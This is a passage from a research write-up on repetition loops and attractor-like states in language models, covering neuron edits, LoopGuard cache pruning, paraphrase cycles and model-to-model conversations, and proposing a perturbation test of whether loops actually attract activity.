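Different loops in the same model also seem to depend on different neurons. The 31B model looped when asked for the episodes of *Firefly* or *The Wire*. Silencing only the neurons that ranked highly for both prompts left 9 to 11 of 13 loops, while silencing the top neurons from each prompt's own list removed all 13. This is consistent with how poorly neuron rankings from different loops agree.

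The best layer to edit may not be the one with the strongest effect on the next repeated token. In E2B, layers 13 to 15 had the strongest effect, but the best edit was in layers 10 and 12.

These edits are active from the first token, so they may keep the model from entering a loop without making the loop any less stable. To separate these effects, we could switch an edit on after a loop has begun, wait until the text changes, and switch it off again. If the model then returned to the same loop, that would be evidence that the loop is stable under the original weights. The researchers suggest reversible edits as future work.

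### Doom looping

The 1,536-token limit in the held-out runs hid looping in the larger models. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the edited E2B and E4B models still finished nearly all their answers, but the 26B and 31B models often kept correcting themselves without reaching an answer, which the researchers call doom looping. In one case, the 31B model spent thousands of tokens on the title of a single episode of *The Wire*. It wrote "I am looping. Let me just list the titles correctly", but kept looping.

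Doom looping can end in verbatim repetition or continue in new words until the budget runs out. The table shows how 48 runs of each version on three difficult prompts ended.

| Model | Version | Repeated itself | Kept correcting itself | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B | Original | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B | Edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 31B | Original | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B | Edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

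The edits cut the number of runs with verbatim repetition from 43 to 22, but the number of runs that finished also fell, from 30 to 19. A detector that checks only for repeated passages would show an improvement, even though the models got stuck more often.

The researchers suspect that these models lack the fact they need, which an edit against repetition can't supply. The edit may also remove useful behaviour. When asked for the 88 constellations, the original 31B model often checked its list letter by letter before answering. With the shorter limit, it gave a complete list in five of eight runs. The edited model gave a complete list in only one, and in the others it skipped the check and started doom looping.

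The results were better for Qwen3.5-4B, a model from a different family. One detector found loops in 181 of 400 answers from the original model. Editing 100 neurons removed the repetition from 111 of these answers, although 54 of those still ran to the token limit. Across all 400 prompts, the number of answers that ended naturally rose from 95 to 166.

### Cutting the loop out of the cache

A transformer's cache is part of its state, so deleting cache entries changes the state without changing the weights. LoopGuard, by Xu and colleagues, does this when it detects a loop. It keeps the entries for the first 32 tokens, an evenly spaced sample of the older text, and some of the recent text, but removes the repeated passage. The model then continues from this shorter cache.

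Without LoopGuard, every run looped on prompts that ask for structured data. With LoopGuard, 1.3% of runs looped for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.7% for Llama3.2-1B. On prompts that ask for repeated drafts and corrections, the rate fell from 93.5% to 2.7% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 94.7% to 2.3% for Llama3.2-1B.

These rates count a run as a loop only if it reaches at least 2,480 of the 2,500 tokens allowed. Runs with LoopGuard averaged about 1,300 to 1,500 tokens, so a model could repeat itself for several hundred tokens, stop after a cut, and not be counted. Even so, the large difference in rates is good evidence that these loops depend on the repeated passages in the cache, as the attention account of loops predicts.

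We can't tell from LoopGuard's success whether the loops are attractors, because a large enough push can move activity out of an attractor's basin. In the two-unit network with two attracting fixed points, pushing both units from 0.96 to below zero makes them settle at −0.96. LoopGuard's cuts are large, and they remove the text that seems to sustain the loop.

LoopGuard cut the cache an average of 4.8 times per run, but the repeated cuts may not mean that the model kept returning to its loop. The detector measures repetition over the last 256 tokens and waits only 32 tokens after each cut before checking again. Up to 224 of the tokens in that next check can be from before the cut, and their repetition may trigger another one.

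Xu and colleagues also tested a version that prunes the cache without waiting for signs of a loop. It made 12.5 cuts per run, and 79.8% of the runs still looped. More than half of the cuts came early in the text. Without those, about five cuts per run remain, about as many as with the full LoopGuard. The number of later cuts therefore can't explain LoopGuard's success, so the timing of the cuts or the choice of what to delete must matter.

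To test whether the model returns to a loop, we would delete text from the cache once, switch off the detector, and count how often the model resumes the same loop. Repeating this with different amounts of deleted text would show how much we can delete before the model stops returning to the loop.

### Changing the activations

Activation patching also disturbs the state, by replacing some activations with those from another run. The Gemma study cites two uses of such methods on repetition. Hiraoka and Inui changed repetition neurons, and Yona and colleagues patched the attention-sink mechanism.

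An intervention applied at every token works much like a change of weights, because the model follows a different rule while the intervention lasts. To test for an attractor, we have to end the intervention and see what the model does next under its original rule. Neither the Gemma study nor Xu and colleagues push a looping model's activations once and then track their distance from an undisturbed run, although others may have done so.

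### Paraphrases that alternate

The text is easier to disturb, particularly when each step is a whole reply. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, models paraphrased their own output for 15 rounds, and the wording soon began to alternate. In one example, GPT-4o-mini wrote that a rule "serves as a safeguard", then that it "acts as a protection", then went back to the first phrase.

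Llama3-70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86 on the study's measure of similarity between texts two rounds apart, where identical texts score 1. A single paraphrase typically changes an original text by 0.68 on the same scale, so we would expect a score of about 0.32 if the models had no tendency to return.

The alternation persisted when the researchers raised the temperature, chose one of four prompts at random each round, or switched between four models. A prompt that demanded more varied grammar lowered GPT-4o-mini's score only from 0.80 to 0.67. The cycle therefore doesn't depend on one particular model or prompt. But apart from the higher temperature, these variations change the update rule rather than disturbing the state.

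Much of the alternation may occur because paraphrasing is reversible. Any text is a valid paraphrase of its own paraphrase, so returning to the previous version is always an acceptable answer. The same pattern appeared in other reversible tasks, such as translating a text back and forth. When the prompt also included the previous version and asked for something different from both, the cycle grew to three steps.

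The researchers also edited 5% of the text after every round, which does disturb the state. The score was 0.77 without edits, 0.73 with synonym replacements, 0.66 with random insertions and deletions, and 0.62 with swapped words. Part of the drop may come from the edits themselves, because two texts with separate 5% edits can differ by about 10% even if the model undoes every edit.

The remaining high scores don't show that the cycle attracts. The alternation under the earlier rule y′ = 1 − y doesn't attract, whereas a two-step cycle that halves any deviation each round does. If random edits shift y by 0.05 (one standard deviation) every round, values two rounds apart typically differ by 0.07 in both systems, so the score can't distinguish them. Values 14 rounds apart typically differ by 0.19 in the first system but only 0.08 in the second. A better test would be to compare texts many rounds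 apart, or to edit the text once and see whether the original pair of wordings returns.

### Conversations between models

When two models converse, each model's replies keep disturbing the other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, with either a copy of themselves or a different model. They then converted each reply into a vector with a separate text-embedding model and removed differences due to the topic.

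When models debated copies of themselves, the replies started out similar, and then each model's replies moved towards a different region. The regions also appeared when the models had no side to defend, and repeated runs with new random seeds ended in similar places. Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like basins", by analogy with dynamical systems.

Their separation score divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own final replies. They treat a score above 1 as evidence of a separate region, but the score can never fall below 1, because the average squared distance includes the spread of both sets of replies. Two models with the same average reply and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The plotted paths separate by model, so the regions may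 well be real, but this score isn't strong evidence for them.

Debates between different models show how far a partner can move a model from its usual region. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated its own copy. Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved along the line from its usual endpoint (0) to its partner's (1). GPT-4.1 nano moved the furthest, to 0.67 on average, and Claude Haiku the least, to 0.27. Some of this movement could be due to chance, because the same estimate of the usual endpoint is used as both the start of the movement and one end of the line. Most models also moved further sideways than along the line.

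A model that resists its partner might have a strong attractor, or its style might depend little on what it reads. The partner also stays for the whole debate, so these experiments don't show whether a model would go back to its usual region. To find out, we could replace the partner with a copy of the model after ten turns and see where the conversation goes.

Other reports of conversational end states only describe where models end up. According to Ko and Geiping, Anthropic reported in 2025 that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude towards symbolic messages. In the forum post *Mapping LLM attractor states*, Bricknell (2026) gave 1,000 long conversations to DeepSeek V3 and asked it after each one which part felt "most alive". The answers formed five clusters, which Bricknell tentatively calls attractors. A commenter pointed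 out that the question might have produced the clusters. Bricknell didn't test whether the model returns to a cluster after a disturbance.

### Why returning text is not enough

In the basic paraphrasing experiment, the model receives only the latest text and a fixed prompt at each round, so if a text recurs exactly, the state between rounds does too. In a repetition loop within a single answer, the state doesn't recur with the text, because the cache keeps everything that came before.

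Suppose we insert "Let me start over" into a loop and the model soon resumes the same sentences. The text has returned to the loop, but the full state hasn't, because the inserted words are still in the cache. We can only ask whether the activations at new tokens return to what they would have been without the insertion.

The text can also stay the same while the activations change. If a push lowers the probability of the next looping token from 99% to 60%, greedy decoding still picks that token. Someone who saw only the text would think the push had done nothing, although a second push of the same size might end the loop.

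Even a return in the activations can be misleading. Suppose an attention head attends equally to every token in a 1,000-token prompt and the copies of a 20-token sentence that follow it, and we disturb the activations throughout the 50th copy. The disturbed tokens receive only 1% of the head's attention during the 51st copy, and 0.5% during the 150th. Their influence on new tokens starts small and halves over the next 100 copies. This happens only because the context contains so many other tokens, so it would happen in any long text, whether or not the model was stuck.

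### How to test for return

A better test would compare two runs that are identical until we disturb one of them. We let a model enter a loop under greedy decoding, save its full state, and continue from two copies of that state. In one copy, we add a fixed vector to the activations of one layer during only one repetition of the loop. We repeat this with vectors whose lengths are 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the typical distance between activations at unrelated tokens.

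At first, we feed both copies the same continuation of the loop, so any difference between them comes from the push. At each later repetition, we measure the distance between their activations at the same word. If the distance falls from 8 to 4 to 2, the rate of return is 0.5 per repetition. We should track the distance for many repetitions, because non-normal dynamics can make a disturbance grow before it shrinks. We should also ignore the drop right after the push ends, since attention to other tokens causes some of it.

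Next, we apply the same pushes to the control proposed earlier, which is matched text with the same copies in a context where the model normally stops repeating them. The table shows how we might interpret the results.

| What happens to the distance | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| It shrinks faster in the loop than in the matched text | The loop pulls activity back |
| It shrinks equally fast in both | Repeated text or a long context explains the return |
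| It levels off well above zero in the loop | Activity can rest at many nearby states, as on a line attractor |
| It keeps growing in the loop | The loop is unstable in that direction |

We then let the disturbed model generate freely and count how often it resumes the same loop, enters another one, or makes progress. The size of the push at which half the runs fail to resume the loop is a rough measure of the size of the loop's basin of attraction. If the model adds a few words before resuming, it will be several tokens behind the undisturbed copy, so we should compare the two at the same words rather than at the same token numbers.

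The result depends on the direction of the push as well as its size. In a layer with 4,096 units, a random push typically has less than 2% of its length along any particular direction. If the activity lacked a restoring pull in only one direction, as on a line attractor, more than 98% of a random push could still disappear, and we might wrongly conclude that the loop attracts activity from every direction. We should therefore also push along the direction that separates looping activations from those just before the loop.

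Greedy decoding can keep the text in a loop that the model would leave under sampling, so we should repeat the free-running part with ordinary sampling, using the same random draws in both copies.

We would need to disturb many separate loops, because disturbing one loop ten times mostly gives information about that loop. If we disturbed 100 loops and half of them resumed, the estimated proportion would have a standard error of 5 percentage points.

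The test is simpler in recurrent networks and state-space models, where the whole state can return to an earlier value. It's simpler still in a looped transformer, where we can push the latent state between two passes while the text stays fixed. The same test could also show whether the rare orbits in Huginn last. After a push, an attracting cycle would bring the state back to the same orbit, a neutral cycle would leave it on a different orbit, and a slowly decaying spiral would continue towards its fixed point.
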